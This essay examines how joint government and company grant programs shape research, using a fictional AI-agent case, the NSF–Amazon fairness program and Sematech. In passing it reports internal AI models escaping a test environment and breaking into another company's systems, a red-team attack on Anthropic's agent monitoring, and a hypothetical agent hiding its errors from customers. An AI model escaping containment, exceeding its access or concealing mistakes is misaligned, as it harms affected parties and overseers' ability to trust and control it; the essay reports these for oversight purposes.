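# Joint government and industry grant programs as a model for funding alignment research

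## What a joint grant program is and where a funder can influence research

A joint grant program is a research program paid for by at least one government body and at least one company. Governments and companies have set up such programs for semiconductors, medicines, air pollution and fairness in AI, and since 2025 for AI alignment. A funder is any government, company or charitable foundation that contributes money or resources. Much of the research raises no special difficulty, but some of it examines whether a funding company's own product is safe or fair, so the company is helping to pay for findings that could reduce its sales.

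### Why outside researchers need money, computing and access

Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, adds in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that such systems should avoid harmful side effects and remain under human oversight. Its *Our priority research areas* divides the problem into two questions: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to, and how to build systems that don't try.

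Model evaluation means testing a model, by giving it tasks or watching it at work, to learn what harm it could do and how it tends to behave. A developer or regulator uses the results to decide, for instance, whether the model is fit for release. Alignment research and model evaluation overlap because alignment researchers need tests to know whether a method worked. External alignment research and external evaluation are done by people whom the model's developer does not employ.

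The developers do a great deal of this work themselves. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers papers from 2020 to March 2025, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations in AI safety and reliability than the leading universities. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives one reason, which is that some research depends on the most advanced models and a lot of computing, and is hard for outsiders to do. It adds that the companies have no particular advantage in many other kinds of inquiry, such as conceptual and theoretical work. For example, a mathematician studying how a weak overseer can check a strong system mostly needs a salary and some students, while someone retraining a large model to see whether a deceptive habit survives needs hardware.

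Few academics have much computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the processors that train and run AI models) at a time, and 85% of respondents reported no budget for cloud computing. Grants have also become harder to win. The US National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in fiscal year 2025, down from 26% before.

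Evaluating AI models used to be relatively cheap. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 to put nine models through nine sets of tests once. A single run is not enough for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps) because their results are inconsistent. On one benchmark, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed eight times. Running all the leaderboard's tests eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

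However, funding does not give researchers access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator see everything and retrain the model. Evaluators are more likely to miss a dangerous ability when they have limited access or little time. Two outside evaluators, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

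Examining a model alone can't reveal some risks, because they depend on how the developer monitors and confines the AI agents it uses internally. Nobody can examine those practices from outside, so Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want evaluators to work inside the companies with access like an employee's. In the second of two short trials, staff of the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Even there, they could not query the model involved.

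Only the developer can grant such access, so a government that wants to pay for evaluation without taking company money will usually still need access from the company.

### Gifts, grants, contracts and who hands over the money

Funders use the word "grant" loosely, but whether money is a gift, a grant or a contract affects what a researcher may do with it. The University of Illinois' *Gift vs. Grant* explains how the university distinguishes them. A gift is irrevocable, and the donor may name a purpose but can't require a report on the results. With a grant, the researcher defines the project, works for a set period, usually reports once a year and publishes freely, while the sponsor can revoke the award and recover any remaining money. A contract buys a service. The sponsor defines the work, alone or jointly with the university, can stop it, and may require review or even approval before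 publication.

US federal agencies follow a similar scheme. Under the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency uses a procurement contract to buy something for the government's direct benefit and a grant to support a public purpose. If it expects to be substantially involved in the work, it uses a cooperative agreement instead of a grant. Companies can use the word "grant" more loosely. The University of Illinois warns in its financial policy that some corporations call unrestricted gifts "grants", and that whether the money is a gift or a grant depends on the terms of the agreement.

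A gift carries the fewest written conditions, but it doesn't necessarily give the donor the least influence, because the donor can choose the recipient privately and decides alone whether to give again next year.

Support can also come in kind, as staff time, data, computing or equipment. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service gives its grantees the federal definition, which covers property or services that an outside party provides to a federally supported project without charge. The federal grant rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, treat both cash and in-kind contributions as cost sharing. Researchers can spend cash on any provider's computers, but a company's cloud credits work only on its own cloud, and access to a company's model lasts only as long as the company allows. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Amazon Web Services and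 Anthropic provided the computing for the UK's Alignment Project, announced in 2025.

A company can fund a researcher in three ways. It can pay the researcher directly, choosing the researcher and writing the agreement itself. It can pay through a government agency, which runs the competition. OpenAI did this when it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million under the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI states that its money does not influence how the project selects proposals. A company can also pay an intermediary, a separate organization that receives funders' money and decides or administers the grants. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) proposes independent agencies of this kind to distribute social media companies' money.

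An intermediary protects researchers from a funder's influence only as far as its founding terms do. The tobacco company Philip Morris International funded the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* describes their 2018 agreement, which made the money conditional on research into "tobacco harm reduction" rather than tobacco control more broadly. The agreement described the foundation as free from the company's influence, but a 2020 revision changed this to free from "improper influence".

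### Five points of influence

A funder can affect research at five stages: the choice of topics, the selection of projects, the conduct of the work, publication, and the renewal of funding. The list adapts one from Lisa Bero, a researcher on bias in health science. At a workshop that the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) records, Bero described a "cycle of bias" with four entry points: the research agenda, the methods, the conduct of the study and its publication. A grant program adds a contest between proposals and a decision about whether to pay again. (Methods and conduct can go together here, because the same terms of access tend to shape both.)

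An invented example shows how the stages connect. A company called Orrery sells an AI agent that does bookkeeping for small businesses. Orrery and a government science agency each put $10 million into a program on trustworthy AI agents. Ana Reyes, a university researcher, wants to find out how often the agents now on sale hide their mistakes from customers.

Orrery's staff and the agency's officials together draft a call for proposals that invites "new methods for making agents report errors". The call doesn't forbid Reyes's question, but the question doesn't fit it. If Reyes gives up at this point, there will be no rejected proposal for anyone to find, which makes the choice of topics the hardest influence to detect. The resulting research can be sound. *The Science for Profit Model* describes companies paying for work whose focus guarantees "safe" results for them, whatever the quality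 of the methods. Akl and Khamis (2019), in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, report that in one sample of research sponsored by food companies, 40% of the projects dealt with lack of exercise and 10% with highly processed food.

Reyes rewrites the proposal as a new method, with a measurement of current products in the first year. It then goes to merit review, where expert reviewers score proposals against published criteria. Reyes's proposal and one other tie for the last grant. At the final meeting, an Orrery engineer says the other one would be more useful in practice, which may well be true. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call it "industrial selection" when a company supports honest scientists whose views happen to suit it and then leaves them alone. The company changes which results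 get produced without anyone having to distort them. US rules guard against a cruder form of influence, in which an applicant buys a place. When judging research grants, a federal agency may not normally favor a proposal because the applicant has volunteered to share the cost.

Suppose that Reyes gets the award anyway. The study needs Orrery's agent and records of its past work, so Orrery decides which version Reyes tests, which records to release, and what counts as an error when it prepares them. Heiss and Freiling point to the same problem in social media research, where a platform can define a concept its own way and share only the data that match. They also describe a large academic study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The researchers had taken precautions, including an independent observer, but it later emerged that Facebook had significantly changed its algorithm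 during the study period. The researchers acknowledged that this could have affected their results.

Reyes finds that the agent concealed one error in nine. The agreement includes publication review, a funder's contractual right to see, delay or approve results before they appear, and gives Orrery 60 days to look for trade secrets. Its lawyers object to the worked examples, which reveal how the agent operates, and its engineers ask for time to fix the fault before publication. Both requests seem reasonable, but by the time the paper comes out, with fewer examples, Orrery is selling a newer version of the agent and can say that the finding is out of date. Some companies also suppress results outright. Bero told the National Academies workshop about internal documents from a drug company that published trial results only when they showed a statistically significant benefit.

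In the third year the program comes up for renewal. Two doctoral students depend on Reyes's grant, and Orrery has not said whether it will pay into a second round. Even if no one makes a threat, Reyes and every other grantee can work out what another paper like the last one might do to the program. The effect compounds over time because, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue, funding leads to publications and publications lead to promotion, so the scientists a company has favored end up in positions of prestige.

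### The case for joint funding, and the stakes of both funders

The simplest argument for joint funding is that alignment research would otherwise have too little money. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that investment in AI's capabilities continues to outpace work on safety, and they call for more public and private spending. The document has more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities. AI companies have the money, know which failures occur in practice, and control the systems in which any solution has to work. A developer that has followed a project from the start is also more likely to use its results. Even Akl and Khamis, whose article mostly catalogues industry influence, accept that companies' resources and technology have at times helped scientists advance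 medicine.

Rival companies often split the cost of pre-competitive research. They are willing to share the results because none of them expects to sell those results directly. Casper and colleagues compare some AI safety research to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange.

However, the company has a stake in the results. Studies sponsored by drug and device companies report favorable results more often than other studies do, and an AI company has the same reasons to want favorable results. OpenAI's assurance about the Alignment Project covers only selection, one of the five points where a funder can influence research. OpenAI also had little influence over the choice of topics, since the fund had opened months before it joined. But a promise about selection cannot control what grantees expect to happen when their funding ends.

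Governments have stakes as well. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calling trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and saying that alignment research "tackles this head-on". A government that wants its citizens to adopt AI would rather hear that the technology is safe. It also wants to avoid being surprised by a disaster, so its interests conflict more than a company's do. Dependence on company money can make it favor reassuring findings. Akl and Khamis cite a report that drug makers paid for 75% of the US Food and Drug Administration's scientific reviews of drugs in 2017, up from 27% in 1993.

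### Research that helps build a product and research that judges it

*What, Me Worry?* contrasts philosophers of science, who have mostly written about how company money distorts research, with writers on science policy, who range from neutral to enthusiastic about industry funding. The two groups probably disagree partly because they have different research in mind.

A useful way to judge whether a funder has a conflict of interest is to ask how a bad result would affect it. Research on a method that makes Orrery's agent admit its errors could help Orrery build a better product, so the company wants to know whether the method works. If it fails, Orrery has lost some grant money and learned what not to try. A study of how often the agent hides its errors evaluates the product itself. If the count is high, Orrery may lose customers or face a regulator, and the more careful the study, the worse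 for Orrery. The company would often be better off without that result, and each of the five points of influence gives it an opportunity to act on that interest. For social media research, Heiss and Freiling recommend limiting collaboration with the companies to topics without a conflict of interest, such as technological innovation.

Much alignment research falls on the building side. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* asks for ways to reduce the risks of misaligned AI and offers investment from private funders for "commercial alignment solutions". Evaluation falls mostly on the judging side, so a funding arrangement that works well for alignment methods may work badly for evaluation, even with the same funders and researchers.

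Research that evaluates a company's work is not always distinct from research that helps the company build. A paper on a new alignment method often begins by showing that the existing method fails, and that method may be a funder's. Evaluation can also help a company build. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The findings assessed Anthropic's safeguards and also showed the company what to repair. Companies can welcome such findings when they arrive early and the fix is cheap. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a pattern consistent with this, in which corporate AI research concentrates on alignment and pre-release testing and gives less attention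 to problems such as bias in models that customers are already using.

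## The US National Science Foundation and Amazon's program on fairness in AI

In 2019, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides about a quarter of federal support for basic research at universities, launched a grant program with Amazon on fairness in AI. Amazon sells the kind of AI systems the researchers would study. NSF published detailed terms meant to keep the company from steering the work, so readers can check which of the five points of influence those terms covered.

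Fairness researchers study whether an AI system treats some groups of people worse than others, and how to prevent it. They have several ways to measure this, which can conflict. Suppose a hiring tool screens 100 applicants from each of two groups. One group has 50 qualified applicants, the other has 30, and the tool picks exactly those 80 people. It is equally accurate for both groups, but it fails statistical parity, which requires both groups to pass at the same rate. Whoever chooses the measure can therefore decide whether a product looks fair. NSF (2021) acknowledged in its third call for proposals, NSF 21-585, that computer scientists had not settled which measure suits which task.

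### Three rounds of awards

Amazon joined the program amid controversy over its sale of facial recognition to police departments, which became public in May 2018, according to The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). Amazon and NSF announced the program in March 2019. Each would commit up to $10 million over three years, as the engineering society ASME reported in *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*, and they planned further calls for proposals in 2020 and 2021. NSF explained in *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* that it wanted to combine the strengths of universities with those of companies that use AI, many of which have data, computing power and researchers who know how people use the technology in practice.

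The program's first solicitation (call for proposals) offered six to nine awards of $750,000 to $1.25 million, each for up to three years (NSF, 2019). By 2021, NSF was offering 10 to 12 awards of $600,000 to $1 million from the same expected budget of $7.6 million.

NSF and Amazon announced the first round of grants in March 2020, as ExecutiveBiz reported, and the second and third rounds in 2021 and 2022. Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* reports 21 grants in the first two rounds and 13 in the third, for a total of 34. NSF (2021) described 11 projects when it announced the second round, so the first must have had 10.

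Most of the projects set out to develop methods. In the 2021 group, one team used crowdsourcing to find bias in AI systems and another worked on structural bias in hiring. In 2022, a Duke University team began building a system to guide the treatment of critically ill patients at risk of seizures, with reasoning that doctors could follow. A University of Illinois team planned tests that developers could run to find which groups of speakers their speech recognizers served badly. This work is close to Amazon's own business, which includes the voice assistant Alexa, but none of the summaries that the funders published in 2021 and 2022 mentions testing an Amazon product.

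Amazon's contribution to each project is hard to determine. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the agency's award lists show only NSF's part of each budget. For the 2022 round, NSF (2022) announced a total of up to $9.5 million. The 13 amounts that Amazon Science lists add up to about $6.3 million, and ten are below the $600,000 minimum for a project. Most of those amounts are probably NSF's share alone, which would put Amazon's contribution at roughly a third of that round's funding.

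### A proposal's path through the 2021 solicitation

To apply to the program in 2021, researchers had to work at a US university or nonprofit research organization. They could not apply as Amazon employees or consultants, and those who held a university post and also worked for Amazon could take part only in their university role. NSF added this protection after the 2019 solicitation, which set no limits on who could lead a project.

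A proposal could run to 15 pages and had to include a section on "embedding innovations in real systems", with plans for pilots or deployments. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked this section. The project also had to "show computational innovation". A researcher who only planned to buy five products and count their errors would have struggled to meet these requirements, even if the results mattered a great deal to the public. She would have done better to propose a new testing method and demonstrate it on the products, as the fictional Ana Reyes did with Orrery's bookkeeping agent.

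The proposal then went to merit review. An NSF program officer usually chose three to ten outside experts and checked them for conflicts of interest. The experts judged the proposal's potential to advance knowledge and to benefit society, the agency's two standard criteria. For this program, they also considered how well the project would address the program's goals, put its results into real systems, and evaluate its progress. The program officer weighed their advice and made a recommendation to the division director.

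NSF stated that Amazon would "not participate in (or observe) the review process or receive proposal information". The company would receive only the total numbers of proposals and submitting organizations, and the number of proposals in each rating category. Henry Kautz, who headed the NSF division in charge, confirmed in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) that NSF alone chose the winners. So an Amazon engineer could not sway the decision at a final meeting, as Orrery's engineer did, and Amazon could not learn from NSF who had proposed to test its products and been turned down.

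If the speech researcher won, NSF gave Amazon her name, e-mail address, institution and budget request. She had written a single budget without regard to who would pay for what. The two funders then told her how they would divide it and asked her to revise it. The solicitation contains no rule for dividing the budget.

She then received two separate awards: an ordinary federal grant from NSF and an award from Amazon, described in the solicitation as "an Amazon agreement (contract or gift)". NSF left Amazon free to use either. The choice could matter a lot because a contract, unlike a gift, can give the sponsor a say over the work and its publication.

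### What Amazon could and could not ask of the winners

Under the solicitation, Amazon could require project reports in a format of its choosing, and could require researchers to join phone calls, meetings or on-site reviews. NSF could attend the calls and meetings. But NSF would instruct researchers not to give Amazon any non-public or confidential information, and would not share with Amazon the reports researchers wrote for NSF.

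This rule helps protect publication because a company usually needs to see a paper early to ask for changes or delay it. If the speech researcher found that Alexa misunderstood Appalachian speakers twice as often as others, and followed NSF's instruction, Amazon would learn of it when everyone else did. The terms also required researchers to "promptly publish all results, data, and software". Researchers could delay releasing data and software that described an invention, but only long enough to apply for a patent.

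Amazon researchers could advise a project if the award winner asked, or if NSF asked and the winner agreed. NSF wrote that these advisers would serve "solely for the benefit of the academic researchers" and would not try to direct the work. Winners were free to ignore the advice. Amazon could also host students as interns.

NSF tightened some of this wording between 2019 and 2021. In 2019, Amazon staff could "be involved with the projects as advisors", and the company could give researchers prototypes, products or computing. By 2021, its staff could only "consult", and Amazon could refer researchers to software that was already public. In both years, NSF stated that nobody would have to use what Amazon offered. The later version made teams less likely to become dependent on Amazon's tools, but it also removed one way they might have seen something the public could not.

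The rules on code and inventions favored companies more. Researchers had to release their code under a permissive open-source license, such as BSD or Apache, which lets anyone use the code in a product and keep the rest of the product secret. NSF and Amazon ruled out licenses such as the GPL, under which anyone who distributes software built on the code must share the new source code on the same terms. They could make exceptions by mutual agreement, such as when a team contributed to a project that already used the GPL. A permissive license helps a small nonprofit as much as it helps Amazon, but a company with a large proprietary product gains more from it than from the GPL.

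Researchers could patent their inventions but had to give NSF and Amazon a non-exclusive, worldwide, royalty-free license that either could pass on to others. Other companies could also get a license, though they might have to pay. Amazon's license gave it a modest commercial return on its money. This probably did little to distort findings, since the license's value depended on whether an invention worked, and Amazon had no reason to want to be misled about that.

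### Where the published terms stopped

NSF and Amazon each managed their own award "at its own discretion". NSF did not publish Amazon's agreements alongside the solicitation, whose terms do not cover when Amazon could stop paying. Suppose the speech researcher's paper about Alexa came out in the second year of a three-year project. If Amazon had paid its full share as a gift at the start, it would have had no money left to withhold. If it had signed a contract with yearly payments and a right to cancel, it could have ended its funding without breaking any published rule. NSF's grant would have continued, but the researcher might have had to let a student go. There is no sign that Amazon ever did this, but an outsider cannot tell from the solicitation whether it could have. A researcher who knew that it could might have been more careful about what to study.

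The solicitation also did not give researchers access to Amazon's systems, training data or internal records, although NSF wrote in *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* that researchers who know more about how industry builds and uses AI "will be able to draw better conclusions" about where the flaws are. The published terms deal mainly with keeping researchers' unpublished information from Amazon, and they do not require Amazon to share any information with researchers. The speech researcher could have bought a device and played recordings to it, but she could not have found out which accents were missing from the training data unless Amazon told her.

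The program's stated purpose is another concern. NSF described the goal as trustworthy AI that would be "readily accepted" and put to work on society's largest problems, and added that the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". That goal is reasonable if the systems deserve acceptance, but a study would not serve it if it concluded that nobody should use a certain system for a certain purpose, however well its makers adjusted it.

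A 2022 project shows how this can affect a research question. A team at Bowling Green State University set out to explain the scores that juvenile courts use to predict whether a young person will offend again. According to Amazon Science's summary of the project, unexplained scores can hide bias and weaken people's "buy-in" to the intervention that the score recommends. The team planned to check whether the scores worked equally well for different groups, which could have produced an unwelcome answer. However, the summary does not discuss whether courts should use such scores at all.

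However, NSF also invited methods for detecting bias in systems as they run, and proofs that certain definitions of fairness contradict each other. A company seeking only reassurance would be unlikely to ask for such proofs. The wording about acceptance can't be attributed to Amazon, because NSF gave a national reason for it: to help the United States benefit from AI.

The program had no safeguards for the renewal of funding either. The solicitation pointed applicants to the Amazon Research Awards, a separate source of funding for fairness research. NSF also expected to hold up to two meetings a year for the winners, one of them probably in Seattle, where Amazon is based. Kautz told Nextgov that students on the projects might hear of future jobs through Amazon's involvement. These opportunities could help students' careers, but they also gave research teams reasons to stay on good terms with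 Amazon after their grants ended, and NSF's rules for reviewing proposals could do little about that.

### Benkler's objection and NSF's reply

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, criticized the arrangement in the journal *Nature* in May 2019, while the first competition was still open. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), he accepted that companies' input on AI is essential, but argued that they must give up their power "to frame research" into the social effects of their own products. He also argued that organizations working to make AI fair should be publicly funded, peer reviewed and open to civil society. According to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research*, Benkler proposed that governments should demand that companies put data in protected databases, and should let publicly funded researchers who are insulated from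 the companies use it.

In an e-mailed reply to AIwire, NSF argued that partnerships give university researchers practical problems to work on and speed up the use of their results. It described the work as fundamental, pre-competitive research whose open-source tools, public datasets and widely accessible publications could benefit many other companies and agencies. It also listed its safeguards: Amazon would not select proposals, Amazon researchers would advise winners only at their request or with their consent, and the company did not seek information that winners did not intend to share widely.

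The solicitations support nearly all of what NSF told AIwire. They limit Amazon's role in selection more strictly than NSF described, since Amazon could not even watch the review. Binding conditions on code and publication support the promise of open results, although Amazon's free license to inventions gave it an advantage over the other companies that NSF said would benefit. NSF's account of Amazon's role during the research was less complete. It said that Amazon's advisers would take part only if a grant winner agreed, but did not mention that Amazon could require reports, meetings and on-site reviews. The 2019 solicitation also gave Amazon those powers.

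None of this addressed Benkler's main concern, which was who frames the research. A company can stay out of every decision about individual proposals and still help decide what they should be about. NSF wrote that it and Amazon had developed the idea for the program in conversation. NSF also saw a benefit in technology companies being able to apply results "rapidly and efficiently" when researchers frame their questions around real-world data and systems, although Benkler was worried about something very similar.

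Other critics made the argument more sharply. An article in The Intercept, by someone who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, listed the program among several corporate efforts to shift the debate from legal bans to technical fixes. Its main example was facial recognition. In 2019 San Francisco and several other cities barred their governments from using it, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) objects that Amazon announced the joint grants while critics were pointing to the harm one of its products did to communities.

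These arguments concern motives and the shape of a whole field, and they don't show that anyone in the program altered a result or dropped a project to please Amazon. An example in The Intercept's article also complicates its case. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, lead author of a 2012 paper that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness, recalled that managers at Microsoft had encouraged the work because an advertising system free of regulatory problems would be good for business. A commercial motive therefore helped start a field whose methods academics later used to criticize technology companies.

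Judged by the program's written terms, Benkler was right about the choice of topics and NSF was largely right about selection and publication. Benkler's proposal also covered access to company data, which NSF had described as valuable but left out of its conditions. It is less clear that public money alone would have produced different research, because NSF might have chosen much the same topics without a partner. Kautz told Nextgov that NSF had been funding work on fairness in AI for some time before Amazon joined.

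### The end of the program and the cuts of 2025

The 2022 awards were the last of the three planned rounds. NSF has since archived the program's page, and the 2021 solicitation is still the latest. The program seems to have ended on schedule, with no public dispute between the funders. Its last projects could run for up to three years, so some were probably still active in 2025, when the government's view of fairness in AI changed.

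On April 18, 2025, NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan issued a statement of priorities, published in the agency's *Updates on Priorities* (2025). Research whose impact was limited to subgroups defined by protected characteristics, such as race or sex, would no longer fit the agency's priorities. NSF then began to terminate grants, including many on diversity, equity and inclusion or on misinformation. It did not accuse the researchers of breaking any rule, and it refused to hear appeals. By May 21 its public list had 1,752 terminated grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025). Grant Witness, a group that tracks the cuts, gives a smaller count in its *NSF Summary*, which includes 85 grants from the computing directorate and 266 from the social science directorate, the two directorates that had run the fairness program.

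At least one of the program's grantees probably lost their award. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* reported that a computer scientist had lost a grant to study how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. This resembles the University of Connecticut's project from the 2022 round, Bias Reduction in Medical Information, but the article does not name the researcher or the grant, so the match is uncertain. The project also aimed to detect false health claims, so it touched two of the subjects that NSF had stopped supporting. NSF's own list is now a poor way to check, because Grant Witness (2026) found that the agency had not updated it since June 2025. Public grant records also omit suspensions, such as those of 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley in April 2026.

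If the Connecticut grant was one of those cut, the government was the funder that withdrew, although critics of the program had wanted to rely on public money. Benkler's objection rested on the assumption that public money would be safer. It does protect researchers from a company's commercial interests, but a new administration can decide that a whole line of research no longer deserves support. Having two funders might have limited the loss, because the awards were separate and NSF's termination would not by itself have cancelled Amazon's agreement. But the published terms did not require either funder to replace money that the other withdrew. Researchers got their best protection from a federal judge, who in June 2025 ordered NSF to restore awards to University of California researchers whom it had cut off by form letter. The agency reinstated 114 awards at 45 institutions.

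NSF wrote in *Updates on Priorities* that it continued to form partnerships with industry "in areas of mutual interest", and it named AI among the administration's priorities. A company that wanted to fund fairness research with NSF under those rules would have fewer projects to choose from. The agency allows research on people with a protected characteristic when the characteristic is intrinsic to the research question, and it gives technology to assist people with disabilities as an example. The Illinois project's work on speech recognition for people with severe disabilities might therefore still qualify. A project to detect false health claims aimed at minority groups would be much harder to get approved.

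## Semiconductor research paid for by chip companies and the US government

Companies have had far more control over semiconductor research than Amazon had over the fairness grants, where NSF kept it out of most decisions. American chip makers choose the problems that university researchers work on, pick the winning proposals, talk to the winners every few weeks and see results before publication. The federal government has often shared the cost. Critics of these programs have complained mostly about who pays and who benefits, and much less about the honesty of the results.

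This research has followed two main models. Sematech, which 14 companies set up in 1987, ran its own research center for its members. The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), which the industry's trade association founded in 1982, collects money from companies and spends it on university research.

### Sematech

In the early 1980s Japanese companies rapidly increased their share of the world chip market, and the US Defense Department worried about depending on foreign suppliers. Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and other companies founded Sematech to improve the way American factories made chips. Congress allowed the Defense Department to match their money with up to $100 million a year. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) puts the federal share at just under half of an annual budget of roughly $200 million.

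Each Sematech member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent employees for 6 to 30 months, and these employees made up about 220 of the 400 technical staff at Sematech's site in Austin, Texas. They bought manufacturing equipment, experimented with it and took what they learned back to their employers. One early goal was to shrink the lines etched onto silicon from 0.80 to 0.25 microns, so that more circuits would fit on a chip. Sematech's bylaws barred it from selling semiconductor products, so it did not compete with its members.

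This was pre-competitive research, since the members all needed better equipment but competed on the chips they made with it. Companies outside the consortium had more reason to object. At first, an equipment maker that developed a machine with Sematech's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Sematech suspended that rule in late 1991 after fierce criticism. The fees also favored large companies. A company with $50 million in sales would have paid 2% of its sales, and one with $3 billion would have paid 0.5%. Executives at smaller companies, such as Cypress Semiconductor, said they could not afford the fees or spare their best engineers for a year.

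The members disagreed about topics too. Sematech's spending on projects with equipment makers grew from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that Sematech had shifted from developing better manufacturing processes to giving money to suppliers. These disputes were among the companies themselves, and any of them could leave after giving two years' notice.

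The government first committed money for five years, and Congress renewed the funding in 1993. The next year Sematech announced that it would stop relying on the subsidy by fiscal year 1997. According to reports that Irwin and Klenow cite, the two sides had understood from the start that the money would end after ten years if Sematech succeeded.

### What Sematech did to its members' own research

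Irwin and Klenow considered two reasons for companies to join. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, some research helps the whole industry, including companies that did not pay for it, so each company does too little of it. A consortium subsidized with public money gets them to do more. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, companies were all running much the same experiments and could save money by running them once together, so they should be willing to pool their research without a subsidy.

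The two hypotheses predict opposite changes in spending, so Irwin and Klenow looked at the financial records of 71 US semiconductor companies from 1970 to 1993. They compared research spending as a share of sales at Sematech members and non-members, after allowing for each company's usual level, its spending the year before, its age and industry-wide swings. Membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in that share, which favors the sharing hypothesis. In 1991 the members in the sample spent $2.2 billion on research, or 10.6% of sales. Assuming a fall of 1.4 points, Irwin and Klenow estimated that these members would have spent about $300 million more without Sematech.

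Their model shows how a company could spend less without learning less. A member's effective research is

E = R + (1 + λ)θS

where R is the company's own research spending and S is the total that all members pay into Sematech. The subsidy rate λ equals 1 if the government matches every dollar. The last term, θ, measures how useful a dollar of Sematech's research is to this company, compared with a dollar of its own. With 14 members of equal size, each paying 1% of sales, and full matching, Sematech adds effective research worth 28θ% of a member's sales. The member can keep E unchanged and cut its total spending by 28θ − 1 percent of sales.

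A cut of 1.4 points implies that θ was about 0.09, meaning that a dollar of Sematech's research was worth only about nine cents to any one member. But each dollar that a member paid in came with 13 from the other members and 14 from the government, so it could replace about $2.40 of the member's own research. Without the government's half, it would have replaced about $1.20, and membership would still have been barely worthwhile. These figures assume that the members were identical and that Sematech's research was a substitute for their own, but they show why the sharing hypothesis gives a weak case for a subsidy.

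The sample behind the estimate includes only six of the 14 founders and 32 yearly observations of members after Sematech began. Companies chose whether to join, and the method can only detect a difference between members and non-members, so some of the gap could come from non-members spending more. Irwin and Klenow also polled the members. Of the five that replied, three reported no effect on their total research spending and two reported a reduction.

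*SEMATECH Revisited*, a 2003 review published by the National Academies, calls the effect small and only marginally statistically significant. The judgment about significance seems harsh, since most of the estimates are about three standard errors from zero. Whether the effect is small depends on the comparison. A cut of 1.4 percentage points is modest for companies that spent more than 10% of sales on research, but it amounted to $300 million, three times the government's annual contribution.

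People also disagreed about whether Sematech had revived the American industry, which regained market share from its Japanese rivals in these years. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in 1992 that such a consortium "can help improve a U.S. industry's technological position". Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year. Irwin and Klenow pointed out that the dollar fell sharply around the time Sematech began, that a trade agreement with Japan reduced foreign competition, and that the market was shifting from memory chips to microprocessors. Any of these could explain much of the recovery.

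Irwin and Klenow's work doesn't quite rebut the government's auditors, although *No Thanks For Sharing*, in the magazine Reason, presented it that way. Sematech could have both improved factories and let its members spend less on research, and Irwin and Klenow's own results on productivity were too imprecise to support a conclusion either way. They called their paper a small step toward measuring Sematech's value to society.

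### A proposal's path through the Semiconductor Research Corporation

Through SRC, member companies pay for individual university projects. SRC's 2023 call for research offered $16.5 million (*Semiconductor Research Corporation announces 2023 Call for Research, $16.5M in Funding Opportunities*, 2023). The members also share the cost of large university centers with DARPA, the US defense research agency. SRC and DARPA have worked together for 25 years, according to DARPA's *JUMP 2.0*. The latest round, the Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0 (JUMP 2.0), began in January 2023 with seven centers, which study subjects such as computer memory, sensors and hardware for AI. NNCI, a network of university nanotechnology facilities, put the grants at $230 million in total.

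SRC's *Hardware Security (HWS)*, a call for projects starting in January 2025, offered some of the smaller grants, up to $105,000 a year per project. A professor might, for example, propose a way to detect whether someone has tampered with a chip during manufacture.

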